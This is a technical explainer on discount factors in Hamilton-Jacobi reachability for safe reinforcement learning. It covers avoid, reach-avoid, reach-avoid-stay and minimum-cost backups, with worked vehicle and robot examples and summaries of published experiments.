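Capping the positive margins at a low level lengthens the horizon without changing γ. The cap leaves the sign of every true safety value unchanged, because it affects only margins that were already positive. However, the critic can no longer distinguish between states whose true values lie above the cap. The longer horizon may be worth this loss if the critic only has to intervene near the boundary.

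### When the discount changes the chosen action

So far, discounting has only mislabelled states from which failure was unavoidable. It can also make a controller choose failure when a safe option exists. Suppose a robot can either squeeze along a wall, where its margin is 0.1 forever, or cross an open floor, where its margin is 10 for 20 steps, and then fall down a stairwell, where its margin is −1.

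The wall has a value of 0.1 at any discount factor, while the floor has a value of 10 − 11γ^20, which is about 1.0 at γ = 0.99. The robot therefore chooses the floor, even though this leads to a fall 20 steps later, which is 0.4 seconds at 50 steps per second. The wall has the higher value only when γ exceeds about 0.995.

The critic correctly labels the starting state safe, because the wall is available, but the robot still falls if it follows the critic. Comparing the learned safe set with the exact one would show no error at this state, but a rollout would reveal a false success, which is a state that the critic labels safe but from which the tested policy fails.

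Between γ = 0.9948 and about 0.9952, the robot chooses correctly, but the critic's value for the floor is still positive (0.05 at γ = 0.995). A system that accepts any action with a positive value could therefore send the robot across the floor. Capping the margins at 1 solves both problems in this example. With the cap, the floor's value at γ = 0.99 is 1 − 2γ^20, or about −0.64.

### Moving the threshold instead of the discount

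If there is a known limit on how late the worst moment can come, a stricter threshold can compensate for the discount. Akametalu and colleagues derive one for their 2018 form, in which L is the upper bound on the margin and λ the discount rate per unit of time. Let τ be the time at which a path meets its lowest margin. The discounted value Z then satisfies

Z ≤ L + exp(−λτ)(V − L), or Z − V ≤ (L − V)(1 − exp(−λτ)).

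The first inequality holds because Z takes the minimum over all times, so it is no higher than the discounted term at time τ. For a doomed state V is negative, and the right-hand side is below L(1 − exp(−λτ)). If no τ exceeds a bound τ̄, every state with

Z > L(1 − exp(−λτ̄))

is therefore truly safe. The 2019 value never exceeds the 2018 value at the same γ, so the threshold works for it too, with γ^k in place of the exponential when τ̄ equals k steps.

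This argument must use the path that is best for the discounted problem. Here that is the path along the floor, where the robot reaches its lowest margin after 20 steps, so τ is 20. Along the wall, the robot reaches its lowest margin immediately, so τ would be 0 and the correction would vanish.

For the car at the level crossing, L is 50 metres, and at speeds of up to 20 metres per second the car reaches its worst margin within 2.5 seconds. The threshold is about 11 metres with λ = 0.1 per second, but only about 1.2 metres with λ = 0.01, which excludes few safe states. The correction therefore works best when the discount is already mild. In the robot example at γ = 0.99, the threshold of 1.8 rejects both the wall and the floor.

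Akametalu and colleagues tested the bound on the double integrator, the point with limited acceleration that must stay inside a box. They set τ̄ = 2 and used λ = 0.1 and 0.2, giving thresholds of 18% and 33% of L. In both cases, the zero level enclosed the exact safe set and the corrected level lay inside it. The approximations were tighter at λ = 0.1.

The correction requires a bound on time that is hard to get for a complicated robot, as is the time to failure in the crash penalty formula. It also assumes that the computed values are the exact fixed point, so no choice of τ̄ accounts for a neural network's fitting errors.

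### Why training starts with a low discount

Shrinking an error a thousandfold can take about 690 sweeps at γ = 0.99, 6,900 at 0.999 and 69,000 at 0.9999. The detection horizon grows at the same rate, so with m = d the worst case is about ten sweeps per step of warning at every γ.

Estimates that are too low cause this worst case. If the estimate for the parked car is 4 metres instead of 5, the backup gives 5(1 − γ) + 4γ. At γ = 0.9, the estimate rises to 4.1 and the error shrinks by a tenth. At γ = 0.9999, the estimate rises to 4.0001, and at γ = 1 it stays at 4.

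Overestimates usually disappear faster than underestimates. The backup immediately caps them at the current state's safety margin, and the effect of a failure then spreads back one step per sweep. A failure 70 steps away takes about 70 sweeps to affect the estimate, even at γ = 0.9999.

*Annealing*, which means raising γ towards 1 during training, uses this difference. A low discount first raises the estimates that are too low. Because V_γ falls as γ rises, the estimates are then too high for each later discount, and the backup only has to lower them. With exact computations on a finite system, one could even finish at γ = 1, because undiscounted iteration converges to the true value when it starts above it. Networks make new errors in both directions throughout training, so stopping slightly short of 1 is safer for them.

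Hsu and colleagues published a schedule with their reach-avoid method, in which the discount plays the same role. After x of T planned updates, they set

γ = min{ 1 − 0.2 × 0.5^⌊20x/T⌋, 0.999999 }.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Training starts at γ = 0.8, and the distance to 1 halves after every twentieth of the run, giving 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on. The discount reaches its cap after 90% of the updates. The run for a point moving in two dimensions used 12 million updates, so each stage lasted 600,000. Every stage has the same length although the later ones have much longer horizons, which suggests that the last stages may not converge fully.

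They report that starting at a very high γ, "say 0.99", made convergence extremely slow and kept the network from learning the value function well. But they also obtained a reasonable value function by training a network on the same kind of point for 400,000 updates with γ fixed at 0.9999, so annealing is not always necessary. It probably matters more when the state is larger and the network starts far from the right values.

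It also helps to set the network's starting values. Chen and colleagues start their critics with a high safety value everywhere (+2 in the sign convention used here), because a network that starts with values that are too low can keep using its own false predictions of danger in its training targets. In several of their problems, Hsu and colleagues first fit the network to the margins. For a pure safety task, both methods give starting values at or above the true value.

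Annealing adds computation. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes it as solving N discounted equations in sequence, and estimates that the paper's own backup, which needs no annealing, takes 1/N as much computation in theory. The estimate leaves out the time each stage saves by starting from the previous stage's result. El-Hajj and colleagues also design a discounted operator that keeps the boundary of the set in place. Limiting the time horizon instead, as *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does, makes the discount optional. Multiplying the raw margin by γ^t gives every safe state the value 0. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out the further drawback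 that the value then has no slope inside the safe set to guide a controller.

### Telling a bad discount from unfinished training

A discount factor that is too low produces false successes at states far from failure, and the warning comes roughly the same time before each similar failure. The policy may also prefer open space that leads to a crash. Training longer at the same γ does not help, because the network is already close to the wrong fixed point. Raising γ should lengthen the warning time by about the amount the horizon formula predicts.

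Raising γ too fast leaves some value estimates too low and others too high. Low estimates from the early stages persist as false failures, and the values hardly change between checkpoints even though many are wrong. High estimates persist in states that information about a failure has not yet reached, and they look the same as those caused by a low γ. If lowering γ for a while makes the false failures recede, the schedule was too fast.

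The humanoid experiments by Chen and colleagues show how easy it is to attribute labelling errors to the wrong cause. Their baseline used the 2019 equation for a fixed walking policy, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. In simulation, depending on the task, 49% to 60% of the states from which the policy would fail were labelled safe. The baseline also gave only about 22% of the available warning time. Their method, which uses many future steps in each update, mislabelled 0.2% to 6.5% of these states.

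The low discount does not seem to explain the gap. Chen and colleagues also ran their own method with λ = 0, so that it looked only one step ahead. This version treated the discount differently from the baseline but did about as badly, mislabelling 47% to 60%. They describe it as having γ = 1, but it ignores the learned next value in 1% of updates, which on average gives exactly the 2019 equation with γ fixed at 0.99.

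The length of training explains more. In these runs, the critic took its next-state values from a slowly updated copy of itself, which moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten gradient steps. Over 2,000 gradient steps, that amounts to roughly ten full sweeps, so a fall could affect the values of states only about ten time steps earlier, or 0.2 seconds at 50 steps per second. In the exact solution at γ = 0.99, a fall would affect the values of states up to 1.4 seconds earlier if m = d. A higher γ would not have helped this baseline much. It needed more updates, or targets computed over more future time steps.

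## Adding a goal with reach-avoid and reach-avoid-stay backups

A robot can usually stay out of the failure set by standing still, so a safety critic alone will not make it reach a goal. A task with a goal needs a second function, the *target margin* l, which is bounded and positive exactly in the goal region. The *reach-avoid set* is the set of states from which some control can bring the system into the goal region before it enters the failure set.

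### Why the set is not an overlap

Hsu and colleagues point out that intersecting the safe set with the set of states that can reach the goal fails in two ways. Both failures can occur with the car at the level crossing.

Suppose first that the goal is a depot 10 metres past the line. A car 30 metres before the line at 20 metres per second can reach the depot by coasting, or stay safe by braking. Its state is in both the set that can reach the goal and the set that can stay safe. But no use of the brake lets the car reach the depot safely, so the state is outside the reach-avoid set.

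Instead of the depot, the target could be a camera that stands 10 metres before the line and reads number plates within 2 metres of itself. The target margin is then l = 2 − |d − 10|, where d is the distance to the line. A car 20 metres before the line at the same speed cannot avoid crossing it, so the car is outside the safe set. But if it coasts, it passes the camera half a second later, before it reaches the line, so it is in the reach-avoid set.

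Including such states makes sense when the goal is a precondition for something else. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a car that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a point where any conflicting traffic can see it.

### The recursion and its discounted form

Take one run of the system and any moment τ that might count as its arrival. The result for that moment is the smaller of the target margin at τ and the lowest safety margin up to τ. The reach-avoid value picks the best moment under the best control:

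V(s) = max over controls and τ ≥ 0 of min{ l(s_τ), min over κ ≤ τ of g(s_κ) }, with s_0 = s.

A positive value means the state is in the reach-avoid set. The coasting car's value is 2, which is the target margin at the camera.

The recursion comes from comparing two options. Counting the present state as the arrival gives min{ l(s), g(s) }. Carrying on gives the smaller of g(s) and the best value at the next state. Since g(s) caps both options, the better one is

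V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) } }.

Like the undiscounted safety backup, this equation has many solutions, but here the wrong ones are too high. For example, a car that has already stopped 40 metres before the line and can only brake will never reach the camera, so its true value is its target margin, −28. The recursion for this state is V = min{ 40, max(−28, V) }, which every number from −28 to 40 satisfies, so an estimate of +5 would persist as a false success. More generally, any solution W satisfies W(s) ≥ min{ l(s), g(s) } and W(s) ≥ min{ g(s), W(s′) } for every next state s′. Applying these inequalities along a run shows that W cannot be lower than the true value.

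Hsu and colleagues restore the contraction by mixing in the result of stopping at once. In the sign convention used here, their discounted reach-avoid Bellman equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ l(s), g(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) } }.

Like the safety backup, this backup is a contraction, because taking a maximum with a fixed number also cannot move two guesses further apart. Q-learning converges under the same conditions. The stopped car's value becomes −28 from every starting guess.

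The table shows the coasting car every tenth of a second. The last column uses the same discount as the third but clips the target margin at −2.

| Distance to the line | Target margin | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9, margin cut off at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | −8 | −0.63 | 1.70 | 0.49 |
| 18 m | −6 | 0.19 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| 16 m | −4 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 14 m | −2 | 1.42 | 1.94 | 1.42 |
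| 12 m | 0 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.80 |
| 10 m | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The undiscounted value is 2 in every row. At γ = 0.9, the first state has a negative value even though the car is about to succeed, so the state is wrongly labeled a failure.

### Why this discount errs on the cautious side

In the avoid problem, ending the episode early can only help, because a longer run may still lower the minimum. In the reach-avoid problem, the best controller already has the option of ending now, so the value of doing so cannot exceed the true value. The discount mixes in the value of ending now, which is therefore too high in the avoid problem and too low in the reach-avoid problem.

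The full proof mirrors the one for safety values. Write M for min{ l, g } and NW for the result of the undiscounted reach-avoid backup applied to W. The discounted backup is then

B_γ W = M + γ (NW − M).

NW is at least M, so the bracket is never negative and lowering γ never raises the result. The rest of the earlier argument then applies with its inequalities reversed, so the discounted value V_γ never falls as γ rises and never exceeds the true value.

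Every discounted reach-avoid set therefore lies inside the true one, and the sets grow with γ. Hsu and colleagues observed this growth on a grid of 81 by 241 cells, where the computed set began close around the target and spread towards the true boundary as they raised γ. A neural network showed the same pattern, with some errors near the boundary. However, the theorem covers only the exact fixed point, and their trained critics for a simple car and a lunar lander produced false successes.

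An exact discounted value also yields a controller that makes progress toward the goal. Suppose V_γ(s) is positive and the system has not reached the goal, so l(s) ≤ 0. The term weighted by 1 − γ is then zero or negative, so the equation can hold only if the best next value is at least V_γ(s)/γ. Always moving to the best next state multiplies the value by at least 1/γ per step. Since values cannot exceed the maximum of M over all states, the system must arrive within a limited number of steps. The undiscounted value does not guarantee this, because it is the same whether a robot arrives now or after a million steps, and a robot that breaks ties badly may wait forever.

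The price is a limited reach. If the target margin stays at −m until the system arrives at a state where M equals b, and the safety margin never gets in the way, the value k steps before arrival is

V = γ^k (m + b) − m.

It is positive as long as k < ln(1 + b/m) / ln(1/γ). This bound has the same form as the detection horizon of the avoid problem, with different symbols. Cutting off very negative target margins lengthens the horizon, as the last column of the table shows, and leaves the true reach-avoid set unchanged.

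As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of each state converges to the undiscounted value. Every success comes after a finite number of steps, and the discounted value of a fixed run rises towards its undiscounted value. Unlike in the avoid problem, convergence holds even with infinitely many controls, because the limit in γ and the choice of controls are both suprema and can be taken in either order.

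Hsu and colleagues also prove that the set as a whole converges, meaning that every state in the true set has a nearby state in the discounted set once γ is close enough to 1. They assume that the true set has an interior and that V is not constant on any patch where it equals zero. The second assumption matters because a value of exactly zero counts as success, and on such a patch the discounted value might count as failure for every γ. They choose γ separately for each state in the proof, so a single γ for the whole set seems to require that the set is bounded. On an endless road, for example, any fixed γ leaves some states too far from the goal to have a nearby state in the discounted set.

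The reversed direction also affects training, because estimates that are too high now correct slowly when γ is near 1, while the backup immediately raises any estimate below M. Fitting the network to M before training begins gives initial estimates at or below the true values. High initial estimates suit a pure safety critic but would be a poor choice here.

### A comparison with summed costs

Hsu and colleagues compared their backup with an ordinary sum of rewards and penalties on a task where a point drifts upwards at constant speed and can only steer left, right or straight on. The point had to enter a target box without touching any of three obstacles or leaving the field. The summed version gave a reward of 1 for a step into the target, a penalty for a step into an obstacle or out of the field, and zero for any other step. Both versions used a deep form of Q-learning, with 50 independent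 runs.

How well the sum worked depended on the penalty size. With a penalty of 1, it learned a decent reach-avoid set, although its paths often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid version. This is unsurprising, since one step in the target then offsets ten steps through an obstacle, before discounting. The reach-avoid version ended with a higher success rate than the sum with the better penalty, and its paths stayed away from the obstacles because the value includes the margin.

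A second field had two thin obstacles below the target. Reach-avoid learning gave the correct outcome nearly everywhere, except around the upper boundary of the set. When episodes continued after a collision, the summed version worked only near the target. Ending the episode at a collision helped on the two sides of the field, but the policy still ran into the obstacles when it started behind them. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the value changes so abruptly at the top of the obstacles that the reward for reaching the target hardly spreads to the states below.

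The discount may also have contributed. The experiment used γ = 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for reach-avoid, and at 0.95 a reward 60 steps away keeps less than 5% of its weight. The experiment therefore compares two complete setups that differ in more than their objectives. It still shows that the summed version needs a lot of tuning, even on a problem with two state variables.

### Ruling out a crash after arrival

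The reach-avoid value does not depend on anything that happens after arrival. The car that passes the camera at 20 metres per second has a value of +2, even though it then crosses the line. This specification is usually wrong for a delivery robot or an aircraft.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, study a stricter task, to reach the goal at some time and avoid failure at all times. Its value is the best achievable smaller number of two, the highest target margin and the lowest safety margin of the whole run. They prove that two problems with known backups are enough to compute it:

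1. Solve the avoid problem for the undiscounted safety value, written V_safe here.
2. Replace the target margin with l̃(s) = min{ l(s), V_safe(s) } and solve the reach-avoid problem with l̃.

This works because the system only has to stay safe once it arrives, and V_safe is the best safety value it can achieve from there. A state counts as a goal only if the system can avoid failure forever after arriving there. The car 20 metres from the line now gets a value of −5 instead of +2, because V_safe is at most −5 wherever the car meets the camera.

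Two targets that the system may visit in either order have a similar solution. Let R₁ and R₂ be the highest target margins that the system can reach for each target alone. The combined target margin is

l̃ = max{ min{ l₁, R₂ }, min{ l₂, R₁ } },

and a third reach problem with this margin gives the value. In words, a good state is one where the system has reached one target and can still reach the other. A one-legged robot that dives head first into the first target would score well on l₁ there but badly on R₂, so the combined margin is low.

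The values depend only on the current state, but the best action may also depend on the past. A robot between two targets must go left if it has already visited the right one, but a fixed rule based only on its current state always sends it the same way. Sharpless and colleagues give the policy two running records as extra inputs. These are the best target margin and the worst safety margin so far or, for tasks with two targets, the best margin so far for each target. They prove that no further memory improves the result. The theorems assume deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions.

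When both stages use discounts, the discounted safety value is too high and the discounted reach-avoid value is too low, so the combination no longer errs in a known direction. For example, a car that brakes past the camera may be 9.44 metres from the line and travelling at 15.2 metres per second. It will overshoot by 5 metres, but with γ = 0.9 and time steps of 0.1 seconds, its discounted safety value is about +1.7, so the combined method would count this as a successful arrival. The safety stage therefore needs a discount factor close to 1, even though the theorem guaranteeing a conservative result may seem to allow a lower one.

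### Training the composed problems together

Sharpless and colleagues train these values with DOHJ-PPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an actor-critic method, in which a critic network estimates values and an actor network chooses actions. It improves the actor in small steps, using fresh data from the current policy. DOHJ-PPO has separate actors and critics for the simpler problems and for the composed one, and trains them all at the same time. At each update, the current critics of the simpler problems supply l̃ for the composed critic.

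DOHJ-PPO trains the simpler policies alongside the composed policy, starting their training episodes from states the composed policy has visited. If the simpler problems were solved beforehand, their policies might train on irrelevant states. For example, an avoid policy trained alone may stay in a safe region far from the goal, so its critic would have little data about safety near the goal. Without these coupled resets, the method did no better than standard baselines.

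The tests used a one-legged hopper, a simulated F16, a navigation task and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, with 1,000 runs per task. DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every task when compared with ten other methods. Most of those methods often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both as the dynamics became harder.

The HalfCheetah tests also added random noise to the velocities. When the task was to reach a goal and always avoid failure, the new method's best success rate was 8 to 22 percentage points above the next method's at up to moderate noise. At the highest noise level, every method did equally badly. With two targets, the lead exceeded 15 points in one setting and 30 points in all the others. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they are better evidence of what the method can achieve than of what to expect from a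 single run. The method's theorems also don't cover the noisy tests, because taking an expectation before a minimum gives a different result from taking it after.

*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) and *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) later extended exact decompositions to problems with an opponent. The first paper also applied them to drug dosing.

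### Staying in the goal region

A tractor that unloads a moving harvester must reach the harvester's side without a collision and stay there. This is a *reach-avoid-stay* task, which requires the system to enter the goal region safely and never leave it. Arriving fast often makes this difficult, since a vehicle that enters at full speed may not have room to stop inside the region.

Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, compute the states with this ability in two steps. They include a bounded disturbance that works against the controller. The first step finds the part of the goal region where the controller can stay forever. With M = min{ l, g }, it solves

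H(s) = min{ M(s), γ max over controls of min over disturbances of H(s′) }.

H is the lowest value of γ^t M(s_t) over time under the best control and the worst disturbance. As with raw safety margins, this discounting makes H zero wherever the controller can keep M positive forever, and negative if M ever becomes negative. The zeros of H therefore mark the states from which the system can stay, whatever the discount.

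The second step makes those states the new target. H itself cannot serve as the target margin, because it is nowhere positive and so gives no reason to arrive. Chenevert and colleagues define h(s) as H(s) where H is negative and as l(s) elsewhere, and then solve

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ h(s), γ max over controls of min over disturbances of V(s′) } }.

This second recursion comes from Li, Lee and colleagues' work on certifiable reachability. With exact solutions, V is positive at a state if and only if the task is possible from there. The controller follows the policy for V until h becomes positive, then switches to the policy for H. The switch is necessary because the policy for V brings the system to the region where h is positive but does not ensure that it stays there.

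The exact sign of H is hard for a neural network to learn, because H is almost zero when the system leaves the goal far in the future, just as a failure far in the future barely changes a discounted sum of costs. Chenevert and colleagues warn that any error in H grows in V. Their rule of thumb is to start the second step only once the zeros of H lie completely inside the goal region.

They tested the method on the tractor and on an 18-variable model of an air taxi that must avoid two other aircraft. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reach-avoid policy.

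| Percentage of runs | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid policy reaches the goal safely | 98.9 | 100 |
| Reach-avoid policy also stays | 0 | 73.5 |
| Reach-avoid-stay policy reaches and stays | 93.0 | 99.3 |

The ordinary tractor policy began to slow down only in the middle of the goal region, while the new one would have slowed down before entering. The starting states came from the set the new method identified, which favours that method somewhat, but this hardly explains the ordinary policy's success rate of zero.

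The learned set correctly predicted the outcome for 95.8% of air-taxi states and 99.4% of tractor states. The tests used the disturbance policy learned in training, which may be weaker than the worst possible one. A state outside the set also counted as correct if the learned policy failed there, even if a better policy would have succeeded. On a cart with two state variables, where a table could replace the network, the computed set had an area of 28.67, compared with 1.98 for the set covered by a hand-designed control Lyapunov-barrier certificate.

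### Settling near the goal at the lowest cost

Sometimes the designer cannot say in advance where the system can come to rest. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) requires only that the distance to the goal region shrink to zero over time while the system never enters the failure set. In its example, a point moves along a line, and the goal is position 1 at any speed. A controller that minimises the time to reach the goal swings back and forth through it forever, while a stabilising controller arrives later and stays there.

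So and Fan use a running cost c(s) that is zero in the goal region and positive outside. If the total cost over infinite time is finite, the cost per step must tend to zero, and with a suitable cost function this forces the system towards the goal. The problem is then to minimise the total cost while always keeping g non-negative.

They turn this into a safety-like problem by giving the controller a cost budget z. Define W(s, z) as the best achievable smaller number of two, the lowest safety margin of the run and the budget left after all costs. Each step spends part of the budget:

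W(s, z) = max over actions of min{ g(s), W(s′, z − c(s)) }.

The smallest z for which W is not negative is the lowest total cost of a safe run. The plain safety value, which ignores the budget, also satisfies this recursion. So and Fan exclude that solution by defining W through increasingly long finite runs and comparing the remaining budget with the margins at the end of each. They also discount the costs slightly to keep the total bounded.

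The EFPPO algorithm trains one policy for a range of budgets, then a second network that predicts the right budget for each state. On an F16 model with 17 state variables, it kept the aircraft safe in 82.3% of runs and brought it to the target altitude and kept it there in 84.3%. CPPO, a standard constrained method, was safe in 82.7% of runs but reached and held the target altitude in only 1.2%. Using a constant budget of 1.8 raised EFPPO's safety rate to 85.6% but cut its rate of reaching and holding the altitude to 2.2%, so a badly chosen budget can remove most of its advantage over CPPO. The random starting states may have included some from which no controller could stay safe, so the attainable maximum is unknown.

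So and Fan cite a proof that minimising the cost stabilises a system without safety constraints, but they leave the constrained case to future work. Their method needs a simulator and does not account for model errors. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) later addressed the same task using discounted values.

### Reaching the goal cheaply

A reach-avoid critic does not measure how much fuel a successful route uses. The usual remedy is to reward reaching the goal and subtract fuel use multiplied by a weight, which the designer has to guess. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) instead requires arrival and safety, and minimises the cost, here fuel, among the policies that achieve both.

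They add two variables to the state. A flag y is −1 until the system enters the failure set and +1 ever after. A budget z starts at some amount and falls by the cost of each step. The new target margin is

l̂(s, y, z) = min{ l(s), −C y, z },

where C is a positive constant. It is negative outside the goal, after any failure and after overspending. Avoidance has thus become part of the goal, and only a reach problem remains:

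V = (1 − γ) l̂ + γ max{ l̂, max over actions of V′ },

where V′ is the value at the next enlarged state. After training over many budgets, a one-dimensional search finds the smallest budget for which V still signals success.

The discount again makes distant goals look unreachable. So and colleagues prove that the sign is right for every successful run of at most T steps if

γ^T / (1 − γ^T) > G / ε,

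where −G is the lowest value of l̂ and ε is a lower bound on l̂ at successful arrivals. This is the earlier horizon condition with m = G and b = ε. To enlarge the gap, they set l to 300 everywhere in the goal region. In their pendulum task l falls to about −987, so even with this gap the bound guarantees the right sign for at most 26 steps at their γ of 0.99. Actual runs can do better, because the pendulum does not stay at its worst position until it suddenly arrives.

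Their algorithm, RC-PPO, reached the goal about as often as the best competing methods in simulation, at up to 57% lower cost. It learned to swing a pendulum back and forth to gain height with little motor effort, and to let the wind carry a small quadrotor at the start of its flight. So and colleagues also ran PPO with a wide grid of weights for the goal reward and the costs. RC-PPO beat the best trade-offs from those runs, so poor tuning of the baseline does not explain the result.

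Because of the flag, two policies that both miss the goal can receive the same value even if only one of them crashes. This makes the critic unreliable for a system that has to give up on its goal, though a separate safety critic could take over in that case. The derivation also assumes deterministic dynamics. If the dynamics are stochastic, the remaining cost varies from run to run, so a single budget no longer determines whether the system will reach the goal within it.

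## Backups that keep the exact set at every discount

The discounted equations described so far change the computed set as well as the values. Multiplying the margin by γ^t preserves the set in an exact solution, because γ^t is positive and shrinks the margin without changing its sign.

### The reach-avoid version

Li and colleagues use this discount in their work on certifiable reachability. They score a run that arrives at step t by

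min{ γ^t l(s_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ g(s_τ) }.

The score is positive exactly when the system is in the goal region at step t and every safety margin up to then is positive. The value V takes the best arrival time under the best control and the worst disturbance. Without the disturbance, the backup is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l(s), γ max over actions of V(s′) } }.

This backup is a contraction for the same reason as the earlier ones. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, its fixed point is positive exactly on the reach-avoid set, so the method needs no annealing.

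From 20 metres before the line, the coasting car reaches the camera after five 0.1-second steps. Its value at γ = 0.9 is 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, whereas Hsu and colleagues' backup gave −0.63.

The discount also favours early arrival, as in Hsu and colleagues' backup. Li and colleagues add that if two policies have the same value at one discount but arrive at different times, the slower one is strictly worse at every small enough discount.

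Their other theorem gives a condition under which V is Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its output changes by at most K times the change in its input. Suppose the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f and both margins have constants of at most K. Two runs that start a distance δ apart and use the same inputs are at most L_f^t δ apart after t steps, so their discounted margins differ by at most K(γL_f)^t δ. When γL_f is below 1, this difference never exceeds Kδ, so V is Lipschitz continuous with constant K. Smooth functions are easier for a network to fit, and in Li and colleagues' experiments the training loss fell quickly when γ met this condition.

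### An example on a line

Li and colleagues illustrate both theorems with a system that has one state variable,

x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d),

where the control u lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The goal is x < −1, and x must stay above −2. The margins are l = −(x + 1) and g = x + 2, both cut off at −10 and 10.

To move left, the controller picks u = −1, and the worst disturbance is 0.5. Together they give x′ = 1.01x − 0.005. The distance to the point 0.5 then grows by 1% per step, so every start below 0.5 eventually arrives and no other start does. The reach-avoid set is −2 < x < 0.5. Solving the recursion for a few starts gives these values:

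| Start | Steps to the goal | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 273 | 0.0000001 | 0.024 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 504 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.0023 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 or more | never | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 or less |

Every discounted column is positive in exactly the right rows. L_f is 1.01 here, so the theorem guarantees Lipschitz continuity for γ below 1/1.01, or about 0.9901.

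Near the edge, for γ above about 0.96, the value is roughly 0.5(D/2)^a, where D = 0.5 − x and a = ln(1/γ)/ln(1.01). When γ is below 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990, a is greater than 1 and the value flattens out as it approaches zero. When γ is between 1/1.01 and 1, the value is continuous but its slope at the edge is infinite. Without a discount, the value jumps from 0.5 to −1.5 at the edge.

### When small errors decide the label

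The table also shows that, at γ = 0.95, a start at 0 has a value of only 0.0004, while a start that never arrives has a value of 0. A network with errors of 0.001 can't be used to distinguish the two, because its errors are larger than the difference.

States that stay safe but never reach the target have a value of exactly zero, because waiting shrinks a negative target margin toward zero. The car that has stopped 40 metres before the line has a target margin of −28, so its value is −28 under Hsu and colleagues' backup but 0 under this one. With a value of 0, any overestimate wrongly classifies the car's state as a success.

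If a run arrives after k steps with a margin of b, its value is γ^k b. It stands out from an error of ε only while

k < ln(b/ε) / ln(1/γ).

With γ = 0.95 and an error of 1% of b, that is 89 steps. At the same discount, Hsu and colleagues' exact solution detects success only up to 13 steps ahead if the target margin is −b until arrival. With a reasonably accurate network, the sign-preserving backup can therefore detect success much further ahead, but it leaves no gap between the values of late successes and those of failures.

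Li and colleagues acknowledge that numerical errors can give late arrivals a value near or below zero. In their experiments, a low γ produced smaller learned sets and faster arrivals, while a high γ could make the value function discontinuous and training unstable. They chose γ = 0.95 for their drone-racing and highway tests.

### Why the avoid case is harder

For a pure safety task, the same discount gives

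V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over actions of V(s′) }.

Doomed states have negative values, but over an infinite horizon every safe state has a value of exactly zero, as in the earlier example of the parked cars.

El-Hajj and colleagues develop the continuous-time theory for reaching a set and remark that the avoid case is "entirely analogous". Their contraction proof does carry over, because it does not depend on whether the controls maximise or minimise. So does their condition for the infinite-horizon value to be Lipschitz continuous, which is that the discount rate is at least as large as the dynamics' Lipschitz constant.

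However, the flat region, where the value is zero, covers different states in reach and avoid problems. In a reach problem, it contains the states that cannot succeed, and values rise along a successful run. In an avoid problem, it is the safe set, where the controller is supposed to operate. All safe actions have the same value there, and a small negative error makes a safe state look like one that cannot avoid failure.

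For avoid values, the sign argument also requires that some control attain the supremum. A reach value is a maximum over both controls and times, so it is positive only if some control reaches the target at some time. An avoid value is a maximum over controls of a minimum over times, so it can be 0, the value of a safe state, even when every control fails. For example, the earlier controller picks any whole number n and fails n steps later with a margin of −1. Each choice has the value −γ^n, so the supremum is 0. As before, closed and bounded control sets usually rule this out.

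Because values can be exactly zero, it also matters whether a state with value zero counts as able to reach the set. El-Hajj and colleagues count such a state at one point but later require a strict inequality. Over an infinite horizon, only the strict inequality works, because a non-strict one would include every state.

They tested an avoid problem in which a car moves at a constant 1 metre per second and steers around a disc. They trained a network on backups computed from a known model, with a discount rate of 1 per second. The network's zero contour closely matched that of an undiscounted grid solution. But with their settings, a car that cannot avoid the disc hits it within about a second, when the discount weight is still above a third. The test therefore includes no failures far in the future, which are the difficult ones for this method. They also leave open whether training with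 a network converges, because fitting the network after each backup can stop the update from being a contraction.

### Between exact signs and usable margins

A constant c connects this backup to the 2018 form. The following derivation does not come from any of the papers discussed here. Subtract c from the margin before discounting and add it back at the end:

Z(s) = c + max over controls of [ inf over t ≥ 0 of γ^t (g(s_t) − c) ].

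The corresponding backup is

Z(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − γ) c + γ max over actions of Z(s′) },

and it is a contraction for every c. Setting c to 0 gives exact signs and a flat safe region. Setting c to the upper bound L gives the 2018 form. A negative c is useless because it labels every state unsafe.

No value can exceed c, because if Z̄ is the highest value, the backup implies Z̄ ≤ (1 − γ)c + γZ̄, so Z̄ ≤ c. Margins above c therefore never affect the minimum, and choosing c is equivalent to capping the margin at c and then using the 2018 form. A state from which the controller can keep every margin above c has value c.

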